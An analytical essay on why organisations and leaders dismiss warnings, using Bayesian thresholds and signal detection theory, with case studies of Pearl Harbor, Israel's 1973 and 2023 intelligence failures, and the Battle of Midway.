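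Some evidence suggests that people adjust their decisions to the stakes roughly as the model requires. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave hypothetical cases to 41 people, nearly all of them practising physicians. Fewer chose to treat when the benefit was smaller relative to the harm, including in cases of a suspected blood clot in the lung, where the probability of disease stayed at 50%. A version of the model that allowed for intuition and regret fitted their answers better than the plain formula. However, the survey gave participants the correct threshold at the start, so it is weak evidence that they would have found one by themselves.

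### Pearl Harbor in numbers

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) develops a more elaborate version of this model, which also covers when to issue an alert, and applies it to Pearl Harbor. The analysis starts ten days before the attack, with information available to the US Navy's war planners. The main evidence is the Japanese carriers' radio silence from 27 November.

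The model uses estimates of how probable radio silence was at each place the carriers might be. The estimate was 20% near the Mandate Islands, Japanese-held territory in the Pacific where analysts expected a lot of radio traffic, and 80% both in Japanese home waters and in the open Pacific, out of range of any target. Silence was therefore good evidence that the carriers were not near the Mandates, but by itself it could not distinguish a fleet in port from one crossing the ocean towards Hawaii. As the days passed, the silence also made an imminent attack on Manila, the most likely target, less probable.

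On 6 December the model still gave only a 2.5% chance of an attack within seven days on Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies. But it had already recommended an Oahu alert on 2 December, when the probability was even lower, because Blum and Paté-Cornell rated an unexpected strike there as 100,000 times as bad as an alert. If we ignore timing, that ratio justifies an alert at a probability of one in 100,000.

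They acknowledge that they found no record of how the commanders valued these outcomes and that they based the costs on their own "sense of history". The model also assumes that a false alert costs no more than a true one, which leaves out the weariness and lost credibility that Betts described. I would not conclude from the model that the commanders of 1941 should have sounded the alarm.

 It does show how a very small probability can justify a cheap precaution.

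### Hits, misses and false alarms

Bayes' rule deals with one warning at a time, while signal detection theory, which grew out of wartime work on radar, deals with the long run. It assumes that evidence varies in strength, as a radar echo does. The evidence is stronger on average when the danger is real, but the dangerous and harmless cases overlap. CREATE (2022), a homeland-security research centre at the University of Southern California, notes that algorithms for screening air passengers have this overlap however accurate they are. Someone therefore has to choose a cutoff above which the organisation raises the alarm.

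The hit rate is the share of real threats above the cutoff, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases above it. The measure of information quality is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average dangerous case and the average harmless one, in standard deviations. McClelland gives the formula d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. The simplest version assumes both groups form bell curves of equal width.

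If d′ = 2 and the cutoff produces false alarms in 1% of harmless cases, the cutoff lies 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average and 0.33 above the dangerous average. Only 37% of real threats exceed it. Swets, Dawes and Monahan explain in *Better Decisions through Science* that there are two ways to catch more: improve the accuracy of the evidence, or change the balance between threats found and false alarms. Better data, with d′ = 3, raises the hit rate to 75% at the same false-alarm rate. Keeping the old data but accepting false alarms in 10% of harmless cases raises it to 76%.

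The hit rates are almost equal, but the total losses differ. The table shows 10,000 cases, 100 of them dangerous, with the same gain of 19 for each justified action and loss of 1 for each needless one.

| Data and false-alarm rate | Threats caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 2, 1% | 37 | 99 | 27% | 604 |
| d′ = 3, 1% | 75 | 99 | 43% | 1,326 |
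| d′ = 2, 10% | 76 | 990 | 7% | 454 |
| d′ = 2, 3.4% (best cutoff) | 57 | 337 | 14% | 746 |

Accepting 10% false alarms catches twice as many threats but leaves the organisation worse off than before. On average, alarms are still real more often than the 5% threshold requires, but those just over the cutoff are real less than 2% of the time. With the original data, the organisation does best by catching 57% of threats, so even a leader who makes no mistakes will miss the other 43%.

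The best cutoff also depends on the prior. With the same data and costs, a leader who puts the probability of a threat at 0.1% instead of 1% would choose a cutoff so strict that only 16% of real threats exceed it. In the organisation's record, this preconception would look exactly like a strong dislike of false alarms.

### Why one miss proves little

A missed threat is weak evidence that an organisation had poor data. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, an organisation with d′ = 2 misses 63% of threats and one with d′ = 3 misses 25%, so a miss is about 2.5 times as likely with the poorer data. By Bayes' rule, an investigator who initially thought good and poor data equally likely should, after learning of the miss, still put the chance that the data were good at more than a quarter.

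It is even harder to distinguish an organisation with good data and a strict cutoff from one with poorer data and a loose cutoff, because they miss 25% and 24% of threats respectively. But over 50 harmless cases, the first would probably raise one false alarm or none, and the second about five. An inquiry into a disaster rarely goes back to count the harmless cases, though. Records of what the leader believed and how he read the evidence can partly make up for this, because they are more informative than the miss alone.

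McClelland makes a similar complaint about judging American intelligence by the attacks of September 2001 and the false claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. He suspects that the miss in 2001 led the agencies to lower their cutoff, which contributed to the later false alarm. He also gives a naval example. In May 1987 the crew of the USS *Stark* did not treat an approaching Iraqi jet as hostile, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. Fourteen months later, in the same region, the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Experiments show that people move their cutoffs when the consequences of errors change. But two incidents on different ships cannot establish that the cutoff moved, for the same reason that one miss cannot.

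### What an objection is worth

Inside an organisation, the warning is often one person's objection, and its likelihood ratio depends on how often that person objects to dangerous systems and to safe ones. Suppose one evaluator objects to 80% of dangerous systems and 40% of safe ones, so her objection has a ratio of 2. A colleague objects to 40% of dangerous systems and 2% of safe ones, so his objection has a ratio of 20. If a leader initially puts the probability of danger at 1%, her objection raises it to 2% and his raises it to 17%.

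He misses more than half of the dangerous systems, so his silence is weak evidence that a system is safe. It lowers the odds that the system is dangerous to about 0.6 times what they were, while her silence lowers them to a third. A leader should take his warnings more seriously than hers but find her silence more reassuring.

She complains more readily than he does, but she is also worse at telling dangerous systems from safe ones. Her d′ is about 1.1 and his is about 1.8. If she raised her threshold until she objected to only 2% of safe systems, she would catch about 17% of the dangerous ones, compared with his 40%.

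An appointed devil's advocate who opposes every plan objects to 100% of dangerous systems and 100% of safe ones, a ratio of 1. His arguments may contain useful evidence, but his objection alone is not evidence that a system is dangerous. If objecting can end a career, people will probably object only when they are very sure. Each objection then deserves more weight, but fewer dangerous systems will draw one.

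A leader can rarely measure these rates well. There may be too few dangerous systems to estimate a rate from, and if an objection stops a release, nobody may ever learn whether it was right. A leader can more easily count how often an evaluator has objected to systems that were released anyway and proved harmless. A leader who dismisses an evaluator as an alarmist without at least that count may be repeating C's mistake of reading a 20 as a 2.

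### Two objections based on the same test

If two evaluators make their mistakes independently and each one's objection has a ratio of 20, the leader can multiply the ratios to get 400. That raises even leader B's estimate from 0.1% to 29%, far above the threshold.

But suppose both evaluators rely on the same test result. The second then objects whenever the first does, whether or not the system is dangerous, so the second objection has a ratio of 1. The combined ratio is still 20, and B stays at 2%.

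Many real cases fall in between. The second evaluator might recheck the first one's calculations without rerunning the test. If rechecking would eliminate half of the false objections and none of the true ones, the second objection has a ratio of 2. The combined ratio is then 40, and B reaches just under 4%, which is still not enough.

Independence here means that the evaluators' errors are unrelated. The evaluators may still agree often because the system really is dangerous. Blum and Paté-Cornell treat related sources as a single source. They also reassess a source's earlier reports whenever a new report changes their view of the source's reliability.

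The same arithmetic applies to reassuring reports. Bar (2025), a former senior officer in Israeli intelligence, writes in *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"* that American, British, French and Israeli intelligence all missed the strength of the opposition to the Shah of Iran. They had assumed that they could rely on the Shah's own security services to judge it, but those services, Bar points out, were never going to admit that they were failing. Four governments agreed that the Shah was secure, but to the extent that they relied on the same source, their agreement was little better evidence than one opinion.

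### When beliefs decide what is collected

The model treats the prior and the likelihood ratio as separate, but a leader's beliefs also affect what evidence anyone gathers. In medicine, for example, *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a "test threshold", the probability below which a disease seems too unlikely to test for.

Suppose a leader can order a test that raises the alarm for 40% of dangerous systems and 2% of safe ones. The test is worth having for leader A, who starts with a 1% estimate of danger. Over 10,000 decisions it would catch 40 dangerous systems and cause 198 false alarms, for a net gain of 562. It is worth nothing to leader B, because an alarm would raise B's estimate only to 2%, which is too low for B to act. Under these assumptions, anyone who starts below about 0.26% has no reason to order the test. If the true figure is 1%,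 B's mistaken belief has also prevented B from finding out. Investigators will later find no strong evidence in the files, so the case will look like one of poor information.

Intelligence services can end up in the same position without anyone deciding against a test. Bar calls this the "streetlight effect". A service asks its collectors for information about the threats it already knows, so their reports cover those threats and strengthen its existing picture.

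Ambitious subordinates can make matters worse. Latham's *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting* presents a model in which analysts who care about their careers distort their reports towards what the president already believes. If they would report that all is well whether or not it is, the report has a likelihood ratio of 1. It looks to the president like independent confirmation, but it only repeats his own opinion.

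A file full of weak evidence therefore does not clear the leader. An investigator also has to find out who decided what to collect, and what that person believed at the time.

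## Case studies: Israel in 1973 and 2023

Israel has suffered two of the most closely studied surprise attacks since Pearl Harbor. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973. Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed the Gaza Strip, attacked on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and abducting 251. After both attacks, Israelis blamed a "conception" that had kept officers and ministers from believing the evidence they had.

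The evidence is better for 1973 than for 2023. A judicial commission questioned the officers and ministers of 1973 within months, and historians have since read much of the testimony. Nobody has yet done the same for 2023, so the evidence there comes largely from leaks, press investigations and the army's inquiries into itself.

### Egypt and Syria, 1973

The conception of 1973 was that Egypt would not try to recapture the Sinai Peninsula until it had enough air power to support a ground offensive, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israeli military intelligence, known by its Hebrew acronym Aman, therefore expected no war for several years. This summary of the conception comes from *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell 2024), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), an American research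 organisation.

Aman believed Egypt would not go to war until it had bombers that could reach Israel's airfields and missiles that could threaten its cities. It had good grounds for this. Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's former president Nasser, was secretly giving Israel documents that showed Egypt's leaders thought they needed these weapons. The belief was correct until about the autumn of 1972, when President Anwar Sadat decided to fight without them. He could do so because his aim was more limited than the analysts assumed. He wanted to put enough pressure on Israel to make it negotiate over Sinai, which did not require defeating it.

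By early October 1973 Egypt had massed its army along the Suez Canal and Syria had done the same near the Golan Heights, and Israeli observers could see much of the build-up. Egypt had announced an exercise, and it had held others before, so Aman explained the Egyptian movements as training and the Syrian ones as fear of an Israeli strike. Two other events fitted these explanations badly. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan came to Israel in secret and told the prime minister, Golda Meir, that the Syrian army was in position to attack. On 4 October the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. In its review of the Egyptian front the next day, Aman conceded that the deployment looked offensive but still called war unlikely, because it believed Egypt's view of the balance of power had not changed.

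Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence officer in Southern Command, which faced Egypt, argued in papers of 1 and 3 October that the Egyptian exercise was cover for an attack across the canal. He listed Egyptian activities that did not belong in an exercise. His superior, David Gedaliah, thought this analysis contradicted the assessment from headquarters and left it out of the command's reports. Aman's chief, Eli Zeira, learned of the papers only after the war.

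Aman had also planted listening devices on Egyptian communication lines for such an emergency, but barely used them. Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli political scientist who wrote a detailed history of the failure, *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), argues that Zeira resisted switching them on, while the chief of staff, David Elazar, believed that they were working. If so, Elazar took their silence as a sign that Egypt was not preparing for war. In the decision model, that silence had a likelihood ratio of 1, because devices that are switched off are silent whether or not an attack is coming.

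Elazar's standing had also not recovered from the alarm of May, when he raised the army's readiness at considerable cost although Zeira thought war unlikely. Some accounts hold that Sadat did intend to fight that spring and postponed, so it may not have been a simple false alarm. If so, Zeira was right that war would not come then, but nobody in Israel could tell that he had misjudged Egypt's intentions.

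Late on 5 October, Marwan met Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, in London and told him that Egypt and Syria would attack the next day. The message reached Israel before dawn. Marwan expected the attack around sunset, but it began at about two in the afternoon. Meir and her advisers took the warning seriously, and she approved a large call-up of reserves that morning. She rejected a pre-emptive air strike, mainly for fear of losing American support. But the army's plans assumed about two days' notice, and it had a few hours.

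This sequence fits Levite's and Dahl's arguments better than Betts's. Meir had received the same reassuring estimates as everyone else, yet she acted almost at once on a specific warning from Marwan, a trusted source. She had not acted on King Hussein's vaguer warning after her intelligence officers played it down. But Marwan's message arrived when the signs of war were overwhelming, so it cannot show how she would have treated an equally precise report a week earlier.

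### Whom the Agranat Commission blamed

In November 1973 the government set up a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. Al Majalla's *The fight over Israel's October 7 inquiry* (2026) reports that the commission heard 58 witnesses in 140 sessions over the winter. Its interim report of 1 April 1974 called for the removal of Elazar, Zeira and Shmuel Gonen, the head of Southern Command. The commission declined to judge Meir or her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, because it held that their political responsibility lay outside its mandate and that a minister could reasonably rely on the generals. Many Israelis disagreed, and Meir announced her resignation nine days after the report.

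According to Hanauer and Connell, the commission concluded that Aman had ample warning but disregarded it until the morning of the attack because it contradicted the conception. The commission also found that Aman's research division had become the only body assessing threats for the state, and recommended stronger analysis in the Mossad and the Foreign Ministry. Zeira later wrote bitterly that the officers had taken all the blame and the politicians none.

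Zeira had an interest in saying so, but the commission's division of blame does leave a gap, because its finding that ministers could rely on their generals does not show that the ministers had open minds. Bruce Riedel, a former American intelligence analyst whom Hanauer and Connell quote, thinks Israel's political leaders also deeply believed the conception, and that it was a policy as well as an estimate. If he is right, Meir and Dayan had their own reasons to find Aman's reassurance convincing, and the commission chose not to weigh those reasons. Its report is therefore much better evidence about the officers than about the ministers.

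### A personality explanation

Several people inside Aman were more worried than Zeira, although they saw much the same material. Bar-Joseph and the social psychologist Arie Kruglanski tried to explain the difference in *Intelligence Failure and Need for Cognitive Closure* (2003). The need for cognitive closure is the desire for a definite answer and the dislike of leaving a question open. Someone with a strong need for closure tends to "seize" on an early answer and then "freeze" on it, so later evidence is unlikely to change their mind. The need varies from person to person, and time pressure or fatigue can raise it in anyone.

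Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski argued that the need for closure was unusually strong in Zeira and in Yona Bandman, who headed the branch that analysed Egypt. They inferred this from testimony and from colleagues' descriptions of how the men worked, as neither man had taken the questionnaire that psychologists use to measure the need. Zeira had little patience for long, open discussions and was harsh with officers who came to meetings unprepared. He thought an intelligence chief owed the chief of staff a clear estimate, even if it might prove clearly wrong. Bandman strongly resisted changes to the wording of papers he had drafted.

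This explains why officers who shared the belief gave it up at different times, which the conception alone does not. It also shows how one or two people could determine a whole organisation's estimate, since they controlled the final text. The inference is weak, however, because colleagues described the two men after a catastrophe, when they knew which habits to remember, and the same stubbornness served both as evidence of the trait and as the behaviour it was supposed to explain. A decisive intelligence chief who turned out to be right would probably have been remembered for steady nerves, and Zeira had been just as firm in May. To separate the trait from the result, researchers would have to measure it before the event and include people who later turned out to be right.

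### Hamas, 2023

By 2023 most senior Israelis thought that Hamas preferred governing Gaza to fighting. Israel allowed Gazans to work in Israel and let Qatar send money to Gaza, and officials expected Hamas to protect these benefits. Eiran, Guterman and Simantov (2024), two of them veterans of Israeli intelligence, describe in *Israel's Oct. 7 Early Warning Failure* how well the belief seemed to fit events. Hamas had stayed out when Israel attacked Islamic Jihad, another armed group in Gaza, for five days. In May 2023 the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, pointed out that Hamas had not fired a rocket in the two years since its last clash with Israel, and concluded that it was deterred. Aharon Haliva, the chief of Aman, had predicted in September 2022 that the Gaza front would be quiet until 2026.

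Netanyahu also had a political stake in the belief. Eiran and colleagues argue that he preferred a weak Hamas government in Gaza to a united Palestinian leadership that might negotiate for a state. If Hamas was preparing for a major war, this policy had failed.

The most striking evidence against the belief was a Hamas document of about 40 pages, which the Israeli army code-named "Jericho Wall". According to Hanauer and Connell, Israel obtained it more than a year before the attack. It described an assault on a sabbath or Jewish holiday, in which drones would knock out cameras and communications at the border before fighters stormed army bases and villages. The commanders of military intelligence and of Southern Command received a briefing on it in May 2022. Two months later the intelligence officer of the Gaza Division, which guarded the border, told senior commanders that such an invasion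 was the gravest threat they faced. Senior officials judged that Hamas could not carry out the plan, and nobody told analysts to look for signs that Hamas was trying to.

Accounts conflict over how widely the plan was shared. Eiran and colleagues write that intelligence never gave it to the relevant military planners, and that Southern Command does not seem to have updated its defences. Both accounts could be true if commanders heard about the plan but did not order their staffs to prepare for it.

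In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, Aman's signals-intelligence unit, reported that elite Hamas battalions were training twice a week, apparently to seize Israeli villages. The analyst, whom the army identifies only as "V.", wrote that Hamas was training for "a big event". A senior intelligence officer replied that her scenario was "completely imaginary" and that she should separate what Hamas did for show from what was realistic. In late September or early October she wrote again, stating explicitly that Hamas had practised the Jericho Wall plan and could carry it out when ordered. Several colleagues agreed with her, but their superiors did not pass the warning up.

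The soldiers who watched the border cameras, mostly young women doing their military service, had been reporting much the same thing. They saw fighters rehearse attacks on mock-ups of villages and a tank, and people approach the fence with maps. These visits increased from once or twice a week to daily, and then became almost constant. A superior told one observer that the people at the fence were farmers. A senior commander threatened another with a court-martial if she kept talking "nonsense". The observers' low rank and sex may have mattered as much as the conception, as Levite suggests. But analysts with more standing were not heeded either. In early September mid-ranking officers told Southern Command that Hamas seemed ready to escalate, and its chief intelligence officer replied that this would not happen. On 27 September Haliva heard a similar argument from the head of the devil's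 advocate unit that Aman had set up after 1973.

### The night before the attack

About six hours before the attack, Israeli intelligence learned that several dozen Hamas members had activated Israeli SIM cards, which would give their phones better reception inside Israel. Alerts from Southern Command and from Shin Bet, the domestic security service, reached the office of the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, at about 1:30 a.m. His staff woke him at 3:30. Halevi asked Aman to re-examine its information without assuming that Hamas wanted quiet. Hanauer and Connell believe this was the first such request from anyone so senior.

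Halevi and the others on the call nevertheless concluded that Hamas was probably holding an exercise. Its members had activated Israeli SIM cards during several earlier exercises, and no attack had followed. The officers agreed to return to the matter later and left the forces at the border as they were. Netanyahu's supporters complain that nobody told him.

The officers' inference was reasonable as an estimate of what was most likely, but they also had to decide what to do in the meantime. Even if only one such night in ten led to an attack, an alert would be worthwhile by the threshold formula if a needless one did less than a ninth as much harm as a justified one did good. Meir Ohayon, who commanded one of the first battalions to respond, said afterwards that one hour's notice would have let him close the roads and have all his fighters equipped and in position. The harm from an alert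 was mainly lost sleep on a holiday, unless the officers feared that visible preparations would alarm Hamas or expose a source. It is hard to see how a judgement that war was unlikely justified not alerting the border battalions, even if it could justify not waking the prime minister.

### What Netanyahu heard

Aman reportedly sent Netanyahu four warnings between March and July 2023, including two letters from Amit Saar, the head of its research division. In July Ronen Bar, the director of Shin Bet, told Netanyahu that war was coming. Eiran and colleagues call these warnings extraordinary by the standards of recent decades. The warnings were based on the view that Iran and its allies, including Hamas, saw Israel as weak because of the bitter dispute over the government's plan to curb the courts.

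Netanyahu told an interviewer in April that such warnings were exaggerated. He seems to have suspected that the intelligence chiefs were using them to stop his judicial reform. Eiran and colleagues describe this as politicisation in reverse. Usually a leader's pressure distorts the analysis, but here the leader discounted the analysis because he thought the analysts had distorted it themselves. His suspicion may have been unfair, but because it concerned the source rather than the evidence, further reports from the same people were unlikely to remove it.

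Netanyahu nevertheless has a partial defence. None of the warnings focused on Gaza, and the general ones pointed mostly to the north, where Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, was the stronger enemy. If he had believed them completely, he might have moved troops to the Lebanese border. He might also have dropped the judicial reform, which could have made Israel look less vulnerable, but by then Hamas had been preparing for a long time. The same intelligence services had assured him that Hamas was deterred. Ten days before the attack, in a discussion of protests in Gaza, Netanyahu, Halevi, Bar, the defence minister and the national security adviser agreed that Hamas did not want an escalation.

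Reports from September 2026 weaken this defence, if they are true. Ynet's *Egypt spy chief flew to Israel 11 days before Oct. 7*, citing an investigation by *The Atlantic*, reports that Abbas Kamel, the head of Egyptian intelligence, visited Israel on 26 September 2023 and warned that Hamas appeared to be mobilising for a major attack. Ynet's *New Oct. 7 warning revealed* (2026) summarises *Wall Street Journal* reporting that Kamel telephoned Netanyahu a few days later. The president of the United Arab Emirates, Mohammed bin Zayed, reportedly warned Netanyahu as well.

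Netanyahu's office denies that he received either warning, and Tzachi Hanegbi, then his national security adviser, denies that the visit took place. Flight records show that an aircraft linked to Egyptian intelligence was on the ground in Israel for 67 minutes that day. Israel Hayom's *Egypt warned Israel of imminent danger from Gaza weeks before Oct. 7* (2025) had earlier reported, partly from classified testimony, that an Egyptian warning reached the Foreign Ministry and Hanegbi's own National Security Council. The Emirati story is less certain. The Times of Israel's *Netanyahu's narrative of ignorance on October 7 is rapidly unraveling* says that *The New York Times* corroborated it with two sources, whereas Israel National News' *Egypt's intelligence chief warned of impending massacre* says that the newspaper could not confirm the original account.

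Even as reported, neither warning gave a date or a target. They may not have been independent either, since both seem to have come from Sufian Abu Zaida, a former Palestinian minister, who has said that he was passing on messages dictated by Hamas's leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar. Sinwar wanted Israel to release prisoners and was threatening an "earthquake". Such a threat is ambiguous, because someone with demands would make it whether he meant to attack or only to bargain. Kamel, too, asked for economic concessions to Hamas, and Israel approved some soon afterwards, which made sense if Hamas could still be bought off.

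The more serious allegation is that Netanyahu kept the warnings to himself. The Times of Israel reports that nobody mentioned them at a security meeting on 1 October, according to the minutes, and that Netanyahu opposed a proposal to kill Hamas leaders because he wanted calm during talks with Saudi Arabia. If the allegation is correct, the officers who puzzled over the SIM cards six nights later lacked information that the prime minister had. That would reverse the usual complaint that subordinates keep bad news from their leaders.

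### The official record so far

Hanauer and Connell blame leaders more than intelligence. They say civilian leaders moved resources away from Gaza, while defence and intelligence leaders would not question their assumptions or listen to their analysts. They wrote in 2024, mostly from press reports, while the prime minister's circle and the security services were leaking against each other. Their conclusion that the analysts were right and ignored is also what the analysts and their sympathisers would have told reporters.

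The army's investigations, however, support much of it. TRT World's *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'* quotes a committee of experts appointed by the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir. The committee found that army units already held "high-quality and exceptional intelligence", and that despite the warning the army did not take the steps needed to raise its readiness. When the army presented its final lessons in October 2026, Zamir gave V. a certificate of appreciation and said that the army must not tolerate "the suppression of critical thinking", according to JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026). Armies rarely fault themselves in this way, which makes these findings more credible than findings against a rival would be.

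The army could not investigate the government. Zamir asked for a wider inquiry into the dealings between different organisations and levels of command. The state comptroller, Matanyahu Engelman, has tried to cover all levels, but a High Court decision froze eight of his reports, at least four of them on the core of the failure. In June 2026 he complained that some of those who went to court had offered to let him publish if he left out the chapters on personal responsibility (Arutz Sheva, *מבקר המדינה*, 2026). The parties to the case included the military defence counsel and former chiefs of staff, so officers as well as politicians seem to have had reasons to limit the inquiry.

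Netanyahu opposed a state commission, whose members the president of the Supreme Court would choose, and proposed one appointed by politicians. Al-Monitor's *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu* (2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 a newly elected parliament gave preliminary approval, by 65 votes to 50, to a bill creating a commission. The bill needs three more readings, and the commission would have a year to publish an interim report. Until then, no official body with access to the papers and witnesses on both sides will have judged whether Netanyahu ignored a warning.

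### Where the dismissals happened

In both cases, most of the documented dismissals of warnings happened below the leaders who are popularly said to have ignored them. In 1973 Siman-Tov's superior did not pass on his papers, and Zeira and Bandman settled the national estimate. In 2023 V. and the observers failed to persuade intelligence officers and field commanders, and Shin Bet managers held back a report from a source in Gaza. Of Ikani's three stages, both cases went wrong at analysis and process, well before they reached politics.

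This does not clear all the leaders, since some of them were officers. Halevi had the SIM card evidence in time and could have alerted the border forces without asking the prime minister. The commanders who heard about Jericho Wall in 2022 could have changed the defence plan. These officers failed as decision-makers, and as the preconception explanation predicts, their recorded reasons concerned Hamas's abilities and intentions more than the reliability of the reports.

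The evidence on the prime ministers is mixed. Meir heard one vague warning, which her officers persuaded her to discount, and later acted on a precise one. Netanyahu rejected several general warnings, partly because he distrusted the people giving them, and may have ignored two that did concern Gaza. Both also influenced what their subordinates thought worth reporting. Two days before the 2023 attack, the army moved two commando companies, about 100 soldiers, from the Gaza border to the West Bank, where the government's priority was protecting Israeli settlers. This weakened the Gaza border without requiring anyone to reject a warning about it.

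### The case for poor information

Israel had no report from anyone who knew when Hamas would attack. After Israel withdrew its settlers in 2005 and Hamas seized control of Gaza in 2007, Shin Bet had little access to the territory and recruited few sources there. Ami Ayalon, a former director of Shin Bet, said its human sources "did not deliver the goods". The one source who warned of an attack expected it in the week after Yom Kippur (25 September), but it came twelve days after the holiday. Shin Bet thought him credible, but managers assumed that other reports would confirm the attack if it was real, even though they had little reason to expect any with so few sources.

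Eiran and colleagues attribute part of the failure to Hamas's deception and concealment. By staying out of Islamic Jihad's fight with Israel, Hamas gave Israel true information that pointed to a false conclusion. Its frequent drills also dulled suspicion in the way Kam describes, whether or not Hamas intended it. Egypt's exercises had the same effect in 1973.

Israel also expected any invasion to involve only a few dozen fighters, so even officers who took the plan seriously would have prepared for a much smaller attack than the one that came. Hanauer and Connell blame leaders' assumptions, but concede that better intelligence on Hamas's capabilities might have helped to change those assumptions.

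But the belief itself caused some of this ignorance. In 2021 Aman reduced Unit 8200's work on Gaza and stopped its collection there at night and at weekends. The unit also stopped listening to Hamas's handheld radios because it considered this a waste of effort. Israeli forces later found such radios on dead attackers. The army closed the unit that monitored Arabic social media. After the rocket fire of 2021 it focused on rockets, leaving three people in the Gaza Division to study Hamas's ground forces. In each case somebody decided that information about a Hamas invasion did not justify the resources needed to collect it, which would have been sensible if Hamas had been deterred. Zeira was reluctant to use the listening devices in 1973 for similar reasons.

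Preconceptions do not explain all the gaps in Israel's intelligence. Shin Bet lost its access to Gaza for reasons that had little to do with the conception, and the same analysts were needed to watch Iran and Hezbollah, which were real threats. Even if Israel had kept every programme running, it might not have known the date of the attack. Missing information best explains why Israel did not know when the attack would come, while preconceptions better explain why it had prepared so little even though it had a written description of the method.

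### What one case can show

All these judgements come from people who know what happened. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) by giving people a description of an obscure war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asking them to estimate the probability of four possible outcomes. He first told some of them which outcome had occurred, though he gave most of this group a false answer. People rated an outcome as more likely when they thought it was the real one, even when he asked what they would have said had they not been told. They also judged the facts that pointed towards it to be more relevant.

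The second effect is a particular problem for an inquiry. A reader who knows about 7 October finds the Jericho Wall document astonishing because the attack matched it so closely. But armed groups write many plans and carry out few of them. Levite's missing benchmark here would be a count of the ambitious plans Israel had captured from Hamas and Hezbollah, and of the drills and SIM-card activations that were not followed by an attack. Almost no public accounts give these counts.

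A single case can still refute a general claim. Meir's response to Marwan's warning shows that a leader who has accepted a conception may abandon it within hours, and the Jericho Wall briefing shows that officers can know a plan in detail without preparing for it. A case can also show how a warning gets lost, as when Gedaliah left Siman-Tov's argument out of a report. It cannot show how often such omissions cause a disaster, because commanders also leave out mistaken arguments, and nobody investigates those omissions.

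V.'s message of July 2023 and the reply calling her scenario imaginary were written before the attack, so neither depends on anyone's memory. But investigators and reporters selected them because the attack happened, and the exchange does not show how many mistaken warnings V.'s superiors had rightly dismissed.

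## Comparisons between cases

An investigator who studies only disasters cannot tell whether leaders' preconceptions explain them. Suppose that in 18 of 20 disasters the leader firmly believed the danger was remote. If leaders held the same belief in 18 of 20 cases where they averted the danger, the belief would not explain why the outcomes differed. Ikani observes that research on warning has mostly examined single failures, and that successes are less visible and often stay classified.

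The remedy is to compare failures with similar successes. In the ideal comparison, which the philosopher John Stuart Mill called the method of difference, two cases are alike in every respect but one, and the disaster occurs in only one of them. Historical cases are never this closely matched, so the value of each comparison depends on what else differed.

### Pearl Harbor and Midway

In June 1942, six months after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Japan sent a fleet to seize Midway, a small American-held atoll in the Pacific. This time American carriers were waiting, and their aircraft sank four Japanese carriers. The same navy faced the same enemy in both cases, so comparing them is a natural way to look for the effect of better information.

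The information had improved a great deal. Before Pearl Harbor the Americans could read Japan's diplomatic messages but not JN-25, a key naval code. According to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*, navy codebreakers in Hawaii under Joseph Rochefort took months after the attack to break JN-25. Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025) adds that they could still read only a small part of what they intercepted. By the spring they were nevertheless issuing daily assessments of Japanese forces' positions and intentions. They reconstructed the grid on Japanese maps and concluded that "AF", the target of a coming operation, was Midway.

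Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered a check on whether AF, the target named in Japanese signals, was Midway. Midway reported by unencrypted radio that it was short of fresh water, and the Japanese soon signalled that AF was short of water. They had little reason to send that message unless AF was Midway, so it was strong evidence that Midway was the target.

Dahl uses this pair to support his argument that prevention needs both precise intelligence and receptive leaders, but two reviews describe his comparison differently. A review from Air University says he finds that information was available, analysed and presented in both cases, and that the major difference lay with the commanders. A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly says he concludes that before Pearl Harbor tactical intelligence was lacking and decision-makers also reacted poorly. E-International Relations'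 *On the Role of Intelligence in the Pacific Theater*, which cites Dahl's book, says that most of the warnings before Pearl Harbor were general, though several concerned Hawaii specifically. If information and receptivity both improved between December and June, the pair fits Dahl's thesis, but it fits equally well with the view that only one of them mattered.

A lack of imagination does not seem to explain the difference between the cases, although an official report quoted by the National WWII Museum blamed it for Pearl Harbor and said someone should have recognised the base as a likely target. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, an air attack on Pearl Harbor had been a standard scenario in the fleet's annual exercises since 1928. In August 1941 a Honolulu newspaper reported that General Short, the army commander in Hawaii, saw a danger of an air raid on Oahu. The commanders had considered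 such an attack but had no good reason to expect it in a particular week.

The evidence before Midway was also less clear than it looks now. In *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway*, Safford (2020) recounts that Rochefort's team disagreed with officers at the navy's codebreaking office in Washington, and Nimitz had to choose between them. Safford is hardly a neutral witness, because one of those officers had replaced him as head of the office. But he quotes an argument for preparing. If the fleet prepared for an attack on 3 June and none came, the navy might look silly, but its ships would have time to refuel and return to their stations. If the fleet was not ready and the attack came, it would be Pearl Harbor again. In the terms of the decision model, Nimitz did not have to be sure an attack was coming before he prepared for it, because a needless alert would do so little harm.

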